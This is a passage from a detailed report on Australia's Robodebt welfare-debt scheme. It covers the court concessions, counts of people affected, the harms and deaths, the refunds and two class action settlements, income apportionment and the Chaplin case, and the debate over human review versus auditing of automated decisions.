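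Stuart Robert, who had become the responsible minister in May, denied an allegation that he dismissed Leon's advice that the scheme was illegal. InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) reports that he told the Royal Commission he took the advice to Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, "within two hours". DHS did not stop raising averaged debts until 19 November, about two months after the opinion.

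Carney (2019) cites an internal Centrelink email of that date ending the practice. Centrelink would now need further evidence of an overpayment before raising a debt. The announcement came eight days after Amato's lawyers filed their submissions, and on the day another law firm began a class action. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the government confirmed that it had changed the policy after receiving legal advice about the challenges it faced. The change applied to new debts and did not cancel those DHS had already raised. At the end of the month, Victoria Legal Aid was still asking how Centrelink would deal with the existing debts.

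### The orders of 27 November 2019

The court was due to hear Amato's case in early December. On 25 November the government wrote to the court to concede the case, and two days later Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to, as The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reported. The orders included declarations, which are a court's formal statements of the parties' legal position.

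The main declaration was that DHS had not validly demanded payment. According to Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment approving the later class action settlement, the demand was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not satisfy that person that Amato owed the alleged amount. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes a further passage, which describes the conclusion that a debt had arisen as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". A conclusion is irrational in this sense if the material could not logically support it, however sensible or careful the official was.

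The settlement covered all three steps DHS had taken against Amato. The middle column gives the legal conditions as her lawyers set them out.

| Step | Main condition in the Act | What the government conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged debt, finally $2,504.42 | She received a payment to which she was not entitled | DHS unlawfully raised the debt by averaging tax data |
| Penalty, finally $250.40 | She failed to give information the law required, or knowingly or recklessly gave false information | DHS had no lawful basis for the penalty on the information it held |
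| Seizure of the $1,709.87 refund | She owed a debt, and DHS had first tried to recover it in other ways, such as a payment plan | DHS unlawfully took the refund, since it had no lawful basis for the debt |

The government also paid Amato's legal costs. Its concession on the refund followed from its concession on the debt, which left unresolved her separate argument that DHS had made no genuine attempt to arrange repayment before taking the money. A person who did owe a debt and whose letters had also gone to an old address could not rely on Amato's case to show that a garnishee was unlawful.

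### What the concession left undecided

Victoria Legal Aid concluded that every debt based only on averaging was unlawful and that the government should refund the money. This was sound legal reasoning, because the defect was in the method, which DHS had also used on everyone else. Formally, though, the declarations concerned one person's debt. Davies did not have to choose between competing arguments, and there was no contested judgment explaining how much evidence the Act requires or whether *Hangan* applies to the current provisions.

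The government accepted the wider conclusion in stages. In February 2020, in its defence to the class action, it did not dispute that averaged tax data provided no legal basis for asserting a debt. On 29 May Robert announced refunds of money collected on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Two days later Christian Porter, the Attorney-General and a former social services minister, publicly conceded that raising debts this way had been unlawful. In July the government admitted in court that it could not validly establish a debt that depended even partly on averaging, unless it had other information showing a consistent fortnightly income.

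Even then, the government argued that it could keep money recovered from people who really had been overpaid. Its lawyers said it had a "juristic reason" to do so, even though its original method was invalid. The applicants replied that Australian law recognised no such defence. The question mattered because a person could have been overpaid even if the debt had been calculated invalidly. The parties settled on the first day of the trial in November 2020, so the court never decided the question.

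When Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he made a declaration, again by consent, that covered all the members of the class action. Under it, a debt decision was invalid if four conditions were met:

1. The person's payment depended on their fortnightly income.
2. The government assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported.
3. It relied solely on tax data for that assumption, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income and no other evidence to support it.
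4. It had worked out the fortnightly figure by averaging the tax data over a longer period.

The third condition does not rule out averaging where other evidence indicates steady pay. The declaration does not specify what evidence would be enough. A contract for fixed weekly hours would presumably help, but it might not show overtime or unpaid leave.

Later staff instructions, released under freedom of information law in Services Australia's *LEX 76259*, state that officers cannot lawfully calculate employment income debts solely from averaged yearly tax data. In some cases, the instructions also bar officers from dividing the pay on a payslip between two Centrelink fortnights when the payslip covers parts of both. Dividing the pay would repeat Robodebt's problem on a smaller scale, because a payslip total does not necessarily show which days the person worked.

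### What the cases did not decide about automation

iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt’s defective algorithm* took the outcome as a warning to creditors generally that they cannot estimate a debt and then blame the computer. That may be good advice, but the orders were about an overpayment under the Social Security Act, and the objection was to the evidence DHS had used. They did not establish that a computer may never make a decision about a debt.

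Amato's case would have been poorly suited to deciding that question, because a person had raised her debt. According to the agreed facts, the process was partly automated, and a compliance officer checked her file and made the final decision. Amato's lawyers called the officer's instructions "highly prescriptive". If the officer could not reach the welfare recipient or obtain an explanation, the officer was to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough to support a debt. The officer's involvement did not make the debt valid, because the officer had no better proof of Amato's fortnightly income than the software did.

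The class action included people who had responded to an automated letter by sending in payslips or bank statements, which DHS then used to calculate their debts. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful scheme had tainted these debts too. Murphy thought the argument would probably fail, and described such debts as validly determined. He was assessing a settlement and did not have to rule on the argument, but his view suggests that an automated letter would not by itself invalidate a debt based on adequate records. In the earlier OCI cases, the software could raise a debt without an officer opening the file. Amato's case did not raise the separate question of whether the Act allowed a computer to make that decision.

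## Harm to recipients, repayments and the final cost

Published counts of people affected by Robodebt range from 373,000 to 648,000. Most of these figures are compatible because they describe different groups. The class action that began in November 2019 produced the clearest account of how the groups are related.

### Counts of people and debts

According to Murphy, the judge who approved the first settlement of the Robodebt class action, the government unlawfully raised debts based on averaged income against about 433,000 people and collected money from about 381,000 of them.

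| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 373,000 people | Those due a refund, as estimated in May 2020 |
| 381,000 people | Those who paid, or lost money to, an averaged debt |
| 433,000 people | The 381,000 plus about 52,000 who had paid nothing |
| 453,000 people | Unclear; it matches no group in the court's figures |
| 470,000 debts | Debts, not people, as estimated in May 2020 |
| More than 500,000 people | "Victims" in a broad sense, as the government used the word in 2023 |
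| 648,000 people | All members of the first class action |

The New Daily (2020) reported the figure of 470,000 debts when the government announced refunds. The same announcement promised money to only 373,000 people because one person could have several debts. The largest figure from a politician is in the Prime Minister of Australia's July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That figure must include people beyond the 433,000, perhaps some who received Robodebt letters but never had an averaged debt.

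The 433,000 figure is lower than the number of people who ever received an averaged debt because it leaves out those whose debts DHS later recalculated from payslips or bank statements, as it did for Ms D in Glenn's report. About 13,000 of these people had paid more than the recalculated amount. Others are among some 202,000 class members who got nothing from the first settlement, a group that also includes people who sent in payslips before DHS had calculated any debt. The 453,000 figure may be higher because it includes some people with recalculated debts.

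The government alleged debts of at least $1.763 billion, an average of about $4,070 for each of the 433,000 people, and collected about $751 million. The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs give totals of $1.73 billion and almost $752 million, while the Royal Commission's overview puts the amount to be repaid at $746 million. These small differences probably arose because officials were still working through the files. Because the alleged debts were unlawful demands, the totals don't show how much people actually owed.

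### Effects on recipients, families and staff

The Royal Commission described the scheme's ill effects as "varied, extensive, devastating and continuing", words Bill Shorten read out at his press conference on the findings (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The commission had heard from recipients, bereaved mothers and the legal services that helped people contest their debts. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, a chapter of the report sets out recipients' experiences, partly in their own words.

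The class action produced a second body of evidence, the objections that 680 members filed to the proposed settlement before the 2021 hearing. Many described what the debts had done to them, including financial hardship, anxiety and thoughts of suicide. Many said they felt ashamed at being wrongly branded welfare cheats. Justice Murphy found some of the objections heart-wrenching. The objections show how badly a debt could affect someone, but not how often it did, because the writers were about one in a thousand class members and had chosen to come forward.

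The debts also damaged people's trust in the agencies they depended on. The Senate committee reported that some people were less willing to deal with government services. In the class action, the court accepted that many class members doubted Centrelink would place them in the right group for compensation. This distrust made the harm harder to repair, because people had to deal with officials or lawyers again to get some of the remedies.

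The scheme also affected staff. Compliance officers such as Colleen Taylor had to work within a process they had told their managers was unsound. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended more social workers to support both staff and recipients, and better ways for frontline employees to give feedback. It also told Services Australia to avoid language that reinforces the shame people may feel about needing government support.

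### Deaths by suicide

According to the BBC's *Robodebt*, the Royal Commission found that at least three known suicides resulted from the scheme and was confident there had been others. Two mothers gave evidence about their sons.

Jennifer Miller's son, Rhys Cauzzo, was 28 when he died in 2017. He had received a debt notice for more than $17,000. Miller said the debt had worsened his existing mental health conditions and that he had told her on the phone he felt suicidal, the Deniliquin Pastoral Times reported in *Anguished mum tells how robodebt let down her late son*. Kathleen Madgwick's son, Jarrad, was 22 and trying to get Newstart in 2019 when he learned of a debt of just under $2,000. According to Riotact, she told the commission that he was very distressed and believed Centrelink would not pay him because of the debt.

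Suicide rarely has a single cause, and Miller's evidence did not suggest otherwise. Suicide Prevention Australia's *Media statement Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says the scheme contributed to immense distress and hardship, which made existing risk factors worse. A debt can therefore have contributed to a death even if the person was already ill.

Statistics on deaths cannot show how many people died because of the scheme. While it was running, a figure circulated that 663 people with recorded vulnerabilities had died after receiving debt notices, but this included deaths from any cause. Some of the several hundred thousand people who received notices would have died in that period anyway. To look for an effect, researchers would need to know the causes of death and compare the suicide rate with that of similar people who had received no notice. Even a higher rate would not identify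 which deaths the debts had contributed to. The figure could also miss relevant deaths, since DHS's vulnerability flags were incomplete. The commission's finding of at least three deaths is better evidence because it rests on individual cases, but it is a minimum rather than an estimate of the total.

Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the commission found individual deaths may have led to internal reviews of those cases, but did not prompt the Department of Human Services or the Department of Social Services to review the whole scheme. Tudge, as minister, knew of two possibly related deaths and did not order a review either. Nieves Murray, who led Suicide Prevention Australia, argued that officials should warn ministers when a policy may endanger lives, as well as when it may be illegal.

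### The refunds of 2020

On 29 May 2020 Robert announced refunds totalling more than $720 million for averaged debts, and the government said it would also return recovery fees and any interest it had charged. People did not have to prove that their debt was wrong. On 1 July the government said it would also reduce averaged debts to zero where people had paid nothing. It began writing to people on 13 July and paying refunds on 27 July.

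By mid-November the government had refunded $707.9 million of the $751 million. It had also withdrawn the debts of 50,518 of the 52,000 people who had paid nothing by 17 March 2021. In October 2022 a new government dropped the cases of another 197,000 people whose debts were still under review.

The refunds returned what people had paid, in some cases years earlier, but did not compensate them for going without the money in the meantime, or for distress, lost opportunities or illness.

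### The first class action

Those losses became the main subject of the class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, run by the law firm Gordon Legal. The lead applicant, Katherine Prygodicz, had twice been pursued for a debt of more than $14,000. The applicants' two main claims were unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had gained money it had no right to keep, and negligence, for which they sought damages for financial loss and distress.

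The parties settled on 16 November 2020, and the court approved the settlement on 11 June 2021. The government agreed to pay $112 million without admitting liability. That was the only new money, and it had to cover legal costs, of which the court approved $8.4 million for work up to then. Gordon Legal had publicised a total benefit of more than $1.2 billion, but that figure included $720 million in refunds and $398 million in abandoned claims, both of which the government had promised before the settlement. Murphy accepted that the settlement was not worth $1.2 billion, though he thought one could infer that pressure from the case had helped bring about the refunds.

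About 394,000 people qualified for a payment, 381,000 because they had paid averaged debts and 13,000 because they had paid more than a recalculated debt. Each person's share was based on simple interest, so it depended on how much money the government had taken and how long it had kept it. At a hypothetical rate of 5 per cent a year, someone who had been without $2,000 for two years would get $200. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* called the actual payments pitifully low, reporting that more than half of recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50.

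Justice Murphy nevertheless considered the settlement very favourable. A barrister appointed to represent class members had estimated that their claims for interest were worth between $39 million and $194 million, and Murphy thought the negligence claims, including those for distress, were weak. The payments were small because they mostly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money. The 52,000 people who had paid nothing and the 202,000 whose debts DHS had calculated from other records received no share, although the settlement also prevented them from making the same claims again. The court let anyone who had objected leave the class action and keep their right to sue.

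Murphy called the scheme "a shameful chapter" and a massive failure of public administration. He thought its central flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, and noted that tribunals had ruled against averaging in about 29 decisions by May 2017. But he saw little evidence that anyone had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

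### How the case was reopened

The Royal Commission weakened that last conclusion. It published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had not seen when they settled. The new material supported an allegation of misfeasance in public office. To prove misfeasance, a claimant must show that an official acted beyond their powers, that the official knew the act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, that the official knew of or disregarded the likely harm, and that the claimant suffered damage as a result.

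In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 approval, although the deadline had long passed. They argued that no judge who had seen the new evidence could have found $112 million reasonable. The appeal was due to be heard in August 2025, but the parties settled after mediation on 2 and 3 July. The government announced the settlement on 4 September.

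Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). He set aside the 2021 settlement orders with both sides' consent, and the government agreed not to reclaim the original $112 million.

The allegations concerned the holders of five senior posts in DHS and DSS. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether any of them had committed misfeasance. Beach thought the difficult part of a trial would have been proving what each official knew. He saw little difficulty in holding the government liable for its officials if the applicants had proved that. He considered the case stronger from 2017 onward, when the problems were well known. He relied heavily on the Royal Commission's report. Three months earlier, the National Anti-Corruption Commission had applied a different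 test and reached more favourable conclusions about some of the same people.

### Payments under the second settlement

The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million, made up of $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million to run the payment scheme. A litigation funder, a company that pays for a case in return for a share of the proceeds, asked for $71.25 million of the compensation, and Beach allowed it $35 million. That and some smaller deductions leave about $440 million, plus interest, for class members.

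People can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss if the government took money from them on averaged debts or if they paid more than their recalculated debt. People who paid nothing can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them financial or other compensable loss. The same condition applies to people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government collected. People who never had an averaged debt receive nothing.

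Class members can instead ask for an individual assessment. This can cover financial losses beyond the money already refunded, up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, up to $20,000 for other personal harm, and uncapped aggravated damages. If the assessed claims exceed the money available, individual payments will shrink in proportion, although court evidence suggested that claimants would receive close to the full amount.

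The second settlement includes bereaved people for the first time. A person close to a class member who died can claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. The Federal Court of Australia accepted that many deaths connected to the debts had been documented, but each claimant must still prove the connection in their own case.

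Several objectors criticised the requirement to provide evidence. One said that people in severe hardship often could not afford medical help at the time, so they have no records of their illness. The objection has some force, since missing records had been a central problem under Robodebt. Beach expected the administrator to take missing documents into account. He appointed Gordon Legal as administrator, partly because he thought an accounting firm might put "algorithmic procedures" ahead of compassion.

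Unlike in 2021, people had to register. About 116,000 had done so by March 2026, and the court later accepted some late registrations. In September, AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people would share the money. On these figures, roughly 300,000 of the 433,000 people with averaged debts will get nothing further. Beach drew no conclusion from how many people registered, but recognised that many class members struggle with any kind of bureaucracy.

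Under projections given to the court, the last fixed payments would go out by February 2027 and the last individual ones by the end of July 2028. AAP reported in September that people would be paid before the end of 2026, which fits that timetable only if it refers to the first payments.

The same article reported that the government was about to introduce laws exempting the compensation from tax and income tests. Otherwise, compensation for an unlawful welfare debt could reduce the recipient's current welfare payments. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, said the money should also be exempt from government recovery arrangements.

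### Projected savings and the final cost

When the government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget, it expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Later budgets extended the scheme, and AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts the total projected saving at $4.7 billion. In September 2019, shortly before the scheme collapsed, the department reported that it had spent $606 million and recovered $785 million, but the government later refunded most of the recovered money.

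| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected savings | $4.7 billion |
| Savings achieved, as estimated in 2023 | $406 million |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | $971 million |
| Net cost, according to the Royal Commission | $565 million |
| Second settlement | Up to $548.5 million |
| Net cost including the second settlement | Up to about $1.11 billion |

The scheme therefore achieved less than a tenth of the savings expected of it, and it cost more than twice as much as it saved. The $406 million presumably came largely from debts DHS had calculated from payslips and bank statements, since it did not have to refund those. The figure in the last row may still be too low, because it adds only the second settlement to the commission's estimate and leaves out the cost of the inquiry, which Money magazine put at $30 million.

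Some published totals are much larger. RNZ (2025) reported that the second settlement brought repayments and compensation to $2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the $1.763 billion in withdrawn debts and the two settlements. But the government had never collected about $1 billion of those debts, so cancelling that part required no payment. The government has returned or agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, of which $751 million was recipients' own money.

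### The time limit on recovering old debts

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended changes to how the government recovers valid welfare debts. Until 2016, the Social Security Act in effect gave the government six years to start proceedings to recover a debt. Parliament removed the limit that year, as DHS was launching the OCI. The Commission recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat people who had received welfare differently from other debtors. It is unclear whether Parliament has done so.

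The commission also wanted Services Australia to adopt a full debt recovery policy, based on the guidelines that regulators give to private debt collectors. Staff would have to consider a person's circumstances before trying to collect, and could not pursue a disputed debt unless the law expressly allowed it. People would have a proper opportunity to challenge a debt before the agency referred it for recovery.

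## Would human review have prevented the unlawful debts?

DHS could pursue several hundred thousand people because its officers had stopped investigating each case. A proper investigation would have prevented many of the false debts. Returning the decisions to officials might not have made the debts lawful, because staff also raised debts by averaging, and officials applied another unlawful method to people's payslips for about two decades.

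### The Royal Commission's argument

The Royal Commission regarded the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm. It was concerned partly because the software applied its rules even when the department's own records contradicted the result, as with the 2010 entry in Ms H's file, which an officer could have understood at a glance. A faulty rule in software also does more damage than an officer misreading one file, because it repeats the mistake in every similar case. People also no longer had contact with anyone who could listen to an explanation, such as that a job had ended in November.

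The Commission thought these problems were especially serious in social security, which it described as "a context in which human discretion and judgment is a vital component" (quoted in Terry Carney, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2026). For some decisions, the Commission thought it best for a computer to do part of the work and a person to make the final decision.

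### The argument that the rule was at fault

The opposing argument is that the debts were unlawful because a yearly total does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, whether a computer or an official divides it by 26. A compliance officer checked Amato's file and raised her debt, but it was still invalid. The software could calculate a debt correctly if someone entered the real fortnightly figures. Automation was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a debt unlawful.

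People also made the decisions that led to the scheme. Officials chose averaging, removed the word "averaging" from the budget proposal and carried on after tribunal members had ruled against them. Carney cites scholars who blame a public service too eager to please ministers, including Paul Henman, whose 2025 article on the scheme is subtitled "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure". Anton van den Hengel, who told LSJ that automation is responsible for our quality of life, called the scheme ordinary human decision-making applied at scale. On this view, extra officials working under the same instructions would have produced the same debts more slowly.

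The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) sets out what a valid debt notice requires. The Secretary, or an official acting for the Secretary, must form an opinion that the debt exists and about its size. That opinion must be reasonable on the information available and rest on a correct understanding of the law. An official who has only a yearly income total cannot form a reasonable opinion, and an opinion based on an unlawful instruction does not rest on a correct understanding of the law.

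The disagreement therefore depends partly on what "human review" means. An official who only applies the averaging rule adds no evidence, but one who investigates as officers did before 2015 may find payslips that can support a lawful debt.

### Averaging by officers before 2015

Officers had long averaged income as a last resort, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission also accepted, but they did so rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement. Some of those debts were probably unlawful too, because a debt based only on a yearly total had the same defect in 2005 as in 2016. The recipient's agreement did not fix that defect. Mr S, the security guard, had agreed that his yearly total was correct, yet he owed nothing.

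The old process nevertheless limited the number of unlawful debts. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and closed roughly a fifth of them without a debt, which leaves at most about 16,000 debts a year. At that rate, they would have raised about 71,000 unlawful debts between July 2015 and November 2019, even if they had used income averaging in every case. The government raised averaged debts against some 433,000 people, about six times as many.

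Much of that difference arose because officers could handle so few cases, so it is weak evidence about their judgement. That limit also left real overpayments uncollected. Someone who thinks the government should recover every overpaid dollar will count this against human review, although DHS had already selected the files most likely to contain large debts.

### Debts raised by staff in 2015 and 2016

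In the year before the OCI went live, staff handled 100,000 discrepancies by hand. They still averaged the tax figure when a person did not reply, so having staff do the work did not make the debts lawful. But that year is a poor test of the old kind of review because DHS had already told officers to stop asking employers for pay records.

The manual year also helps separate the effect of dropping investigations from that of the software. Without the investigation, staff handled five times as many cases a year as officers had before. In its first ten months, the OCI handled cases at a rate of about 271,000 a year, or 2.7 times the manual figure. These numbers count slightly different things, and staffing may have changed, but dropping the investigation seems to have increased the number of cases more than automating the remaining work did.

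Anyone who telephoned during the manual phase reached an officer who could correct the figures. But the response to the 2015 pilot suggests that these officers could have improved the evidence in perhaps only one case in five. In the other cases, someone would have had to look for evidence without waiting for the person to call.

Working by hand let compliance officer Colleen Taylor spot the problem months before the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) started, but she had no power to stop the process.

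### Income apportionment

Income apportionment, a method Centrelink used on payslips, is the best evidence that human involvement does not guarantee lawful decisions. A worker's pay period often covered parts of two Centrelink fortnights. If the payslip did not show the days worked, Centrelink spread the pay evenly over the period and counted some of it in each fortnight. In *Lessons in lawfulness*, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson (2023), distinguishes apportionment from Robodebt's averaging because apportionment covered a payslip period, typically a week to a month, instead of a year.

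Anderson gives the example of a casual worker whose $1,400 payslip covers the second half of one Centrelink fortnight and the first half of the next. The worker earned $1,120 in the first fortnight and $280 in the second, but apportionment counts $700 in each. The table uses the invented payment values from earlier (a $500 payment, a $100 free area and a taper of 50 cents). It also includes the method that the High Court approved in 2026 for cases where nobody can tell when the person earned the money, and assumes that the employer paid the worker in the second fortnight.

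| How officials count the $1,400 | Income in each fortnight | Payment due in each fortnight | Total due |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the days worked | $1,120 and $280 | $0 and $410 | $410 |
| Apportionment | $700 and $700 | $200 and $200 | $400 |
| By the date of payment, if the days are unknown | $0 and $1,400 | $500 and $0 | $500 |

If Centrelink had paid this person correctly, apportionment would show an underpayment of $200 in the first fortnight and an overpayment of $210 in the second. These errors are small, but they can recur with every payslip.

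The Act allowed Centrelink to spread earnings within a fortnight, but across fortnights only for people with regular hours and pay. Centrelink did not follow that limit from at least 2003, according to Anderson. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* dates the practice from the early 1990s and calls it a "genuine misinterpretation of the law". Anderson also accepted that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the legislation, unlike in Robodebt, where they knew the scheme needed a change in the law.

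The practice stopped on 7 December 2020 because an unrelated amendment made Centrelink count wages when the employer paid them. Senator Rex Patrick had questioned the practice's legality at a hearing that October, and two tribunal decisions in February 2021 required Services Australia to recalculate debts. By 2023 the agencies had identified about 13,000 affected debt reviews and 87,000 potential debts. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) gives a far higher figure for the number of people with debts calculated this way. Both figures can be right because the agencies had counted only the cases they had found so far, and Anderson warned there might be more.

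Anderson blames the mistake on decision-makers who misapplied the section, whereas Carney blames Services Australia's computer systems. If Carney is right, apportionment was not purely a human error. But Centrelink had applied the method for years before DHS automated its debt process in 2016, and officials who had real payslips did not correct it.

### The *Chaplin* case and the 2025 Act

Matthew Chaplin worked casual shifts at a grocery store while receiving Youth Allowance in 2014 and 2015. His working week ran from Monday to Sunday, but his Centrelink fortnight ended on a Wednesday, and his payslips did not show which days he had worked. He also mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. In October 2019 he received a notice for a debt of $911.98.

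Three senior tribunal members later examined the case. They had his payslips and his evidence but could not tell, for instance, whether he had earned $473.55 in the last days of one fortnight or the first days of the next. They reduced the debt to $806.16. Neither side would defend their method on appeal, and the Full Federal Court unanimously held that it was wrong in law. The error did not change the amount, because the government's method gave the same figure.

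Chaplin argued that officials had to leave out any income they could not assign to the fortnight in which he earned it. Justice Kennett agreed, reasoning that the correct rate of payment could not change with the evidence an official had. The other two judges disagreed, and in June 2026 the High Court unanimously dismissed Chaplin's appeal. It held that the law before December 2020 required officials to count such income in the fortnight when the person received it.

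The ruling did not make apportionment lawful. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) describes the method as unauthorised and says it produced a large number of unlawful debts. The ruling also does not help to justify Robodebt, because the scheme relied on yearly income totals, which, unlike payslips, cannot show when a person received money.

Parliament had already dealt with the old debts in the Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No 2) Act 2025. Carney describes this as retrospective legislation, accompanied by an "arbitrary" compensation scheme. Michael Lye, the secretary of DSS, said after the judgment that people could apply for up to $600 for each eligible debt raised before 5 December 2025. According to the department, the median affected debt was $330 and the debts were 19 years old on average. The High Court also describes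 a six-year limit on court action to recover a welfare debt, so Parliament appears to have restored the limit it removed in 2016. The six years start when an official knew, or should have known, how the debt arose, so much older debts can still be recoverable.

### Lawful debts and the number of wrong ones

Human review can prevent an unlawful debt if the official finds evidence to support the debt, or recognises that the rule is wrong and refuses to apply it. Officers before 2015 often found such evidence, but over two decades of apportionment, officials did not reject the rule often enough to end the practice.

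A lawful debt decision can also be inaccurate. In the table above, the approach the High Court approved gives the worker $90 more than the real dates of work would, and the worker has no debt for that $90 if nobody can establish the dates. Averaging could produce the right amount by chance, but that would not give the government lawful grounds to demand it.

The number of wrong debts depends on how fast officials issue debts, what share are wrong and how long the error lasts:

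N = r × p × T

Here r is the number of debts issued each month, p is the share that are wrong, and T is the number of months before someone stops the practice. Human review usually reduces r because checking each debt takes time. It reduces p if the official finds better evidence, and it reduces T only if someone sees the pattern and can persuade the department to act.

A hypothetical system that issues 20,000 debts a month, half of them wrong, would produce 480,000 wrong debts in four years. One that issues 2,000 a month with the same error rate would produce 240,000 in twenty years. Robodebt caused an outcry within months of its full rollout because it sent large demands to many people at once. Apportionment errors were small and looked routine, which may be why they continued for so long. Human review would therefore have reduced the damage Robodebt did at any given time, but a slower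 scheme with smaller debts might also have lasted longer.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs evidence that the computer did not already have. Ms D's payslips gave specialist officers such evidence, while the officer in Amato's case had only the tax data and her unverified declarations. The Secretary can legally require people and organisations to provide information, but the High Court thought the Act should not be read as requiring extensive inquiries before every calculation. A department can therefore reasonably settle some cases on imperfect records. Chaplin's case shows that some facts cannot be recovered, since even three senior tribunal members could not work out which days he had worked five years before his debt notice.

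Finding evidence takes time, and DHS would have needed about 39 times its old capacity to investigate every case it planned to open in 2016–17. In Amato's case, the officer raised the debt less than an hour after the last phone call, but the café later took a week to supply her pay records.

The reviewer must also have authority to reject the result. The officer in Amato's case had little, because DHS's instructions settled what to do if nobody answered. Anderson found a similar fault in DSS's instructions on apportionment debts, which stated that the department did not expect officials to reopen old decisions on their own initiative. Although the instructions did not forbid this, Anderson thought they would discourage officials from using a discretion the law gave them. The agencies disputed that but agreed to clarify the wording. Some current tools give officials even less authority. Carney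 notes that officials have no routine way to override the algorithm that sorts job seekers into employment services.

Targets can undo the benefits of human review. Officers judged by the number of reviews they complete, or the money they recover, have a reason to accept the first figure they see. The branch that proposed Robodebt was under pressure to carry out more reviews, and the government had already counted the savings in its budget. An officer who asked for more records would have slowed the work and probably reduced the savings.

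Even a reviewer with documents can get a case wrong, as happened when Ms H first asked for a reassessment. Reviewers may also lose the skill to spot errors if they rarely calculate anything themselves. Janina Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a related worry about "cognitive surrender", that students who use language models for assignments fail to develop research and critical thinking skills. An officer who only confirms a computer's figure would get similarly little practice at working out a debt from payslips.

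### Carney's case for checking whole systems

Carney argues that reviewing decisions one at a time cannot keep up with automation. He calculates that only about one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, out of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Even on the Federal Court's lower count of 433,000 people with averaged debts, only about one person in 1,100 reached it. The number of tribunal cases is approximate because DHS had not labelled them as Robodebt cases, and staff had to find them by searching the files for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings.

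People had to go through internal reviews before they could reach the tribunal, and the department sometimes avoided or delayed making the formal decision they needed in order to appeal. Those who reached the tribunal often won. Carney counts around 210 first-level decisions against Robodebt. The government took none of them to a ruling at the next level, where the hearing and reasons would have been public. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept using the method.

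Carney also imagines a future scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality. Courts finally ended Robodebt on a point of law, and Carney doubts that, under the rules of the time, anything short of a change of government would have ended a lawful but inaccurate version. Compulsory human review would not necessarily help, since an official could apply a lawful but badly designed rule just as a computer would.

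Carney therefore wants a regulator that can audit automated systems and enforce standards without waiting for complaints. One model he favours, proposed by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, is a body that would review individual cases on request and high-profile ones automatically, and would continually monitor whether each system still worked as intended. Carney would also give experts access to the algorithms and judge systems by the total harm they could do. He objects to lighter rules for "low-risk" decisions because an apportionment error of a few dollars a fortnight would look low-risk, even though Centrelink repeated it on a huge scale.

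The response to apportionment supports much of this argument. The agencies planned to recalculate affected debts only for people who asked, although few could have known that Centrelink had miscalculated their income. Anderson recommended a policy on when officials should recalculate debts without being asked. He returned to the affected debts in a second report, *Accountability in Action* (Anderson 2023). The agencies committed to carrying out the recommendations of both reports, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Income apportionment*. In December 2024 the tribunal used a new power to refer the problem to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. Carney nonetheless credits the department with pausing debt recovery fairly promptly after the tribunal's 2024 ruling in Chaplin's case. He notes that after similar rulings in Britain,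 the government refused to rebuild its Universal Credit system because of the cost.

Individual review may also be getting harder to provide. Boughey reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Unless those bodies get more staff, people with an incorrect debt may wait longer for a review.

An audit could not replace that person. It might have found that averaging was unreliable, but somebody still had to open Ms H's file to learn when she had left her job. A regulator would also depend on its staff being willing to confront a department. Carney acknowledges that the Ombudsman already had strong powers during Robodebt and did not use them. DHS had itself done part of an auditor's work in 2014, when it compared averaged debts with hand-calculated ones, and it went ahead despite the result. A regulator would therefore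 need access to such results and the power to stop a scheme because of them.

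## The law on automated government decisions and its reform since 2023

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which Parliament added in 2001, lets the secretary of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. It largely settled whether a computer may lawfully decide that someone owes a welfare debt, a question the orders in Amato's case did not resolve. The OCI therefore had a legal basis for using software to raise debts, but not for raising them from a yearly average, because section 6A does not change what must be established before a debt exists.

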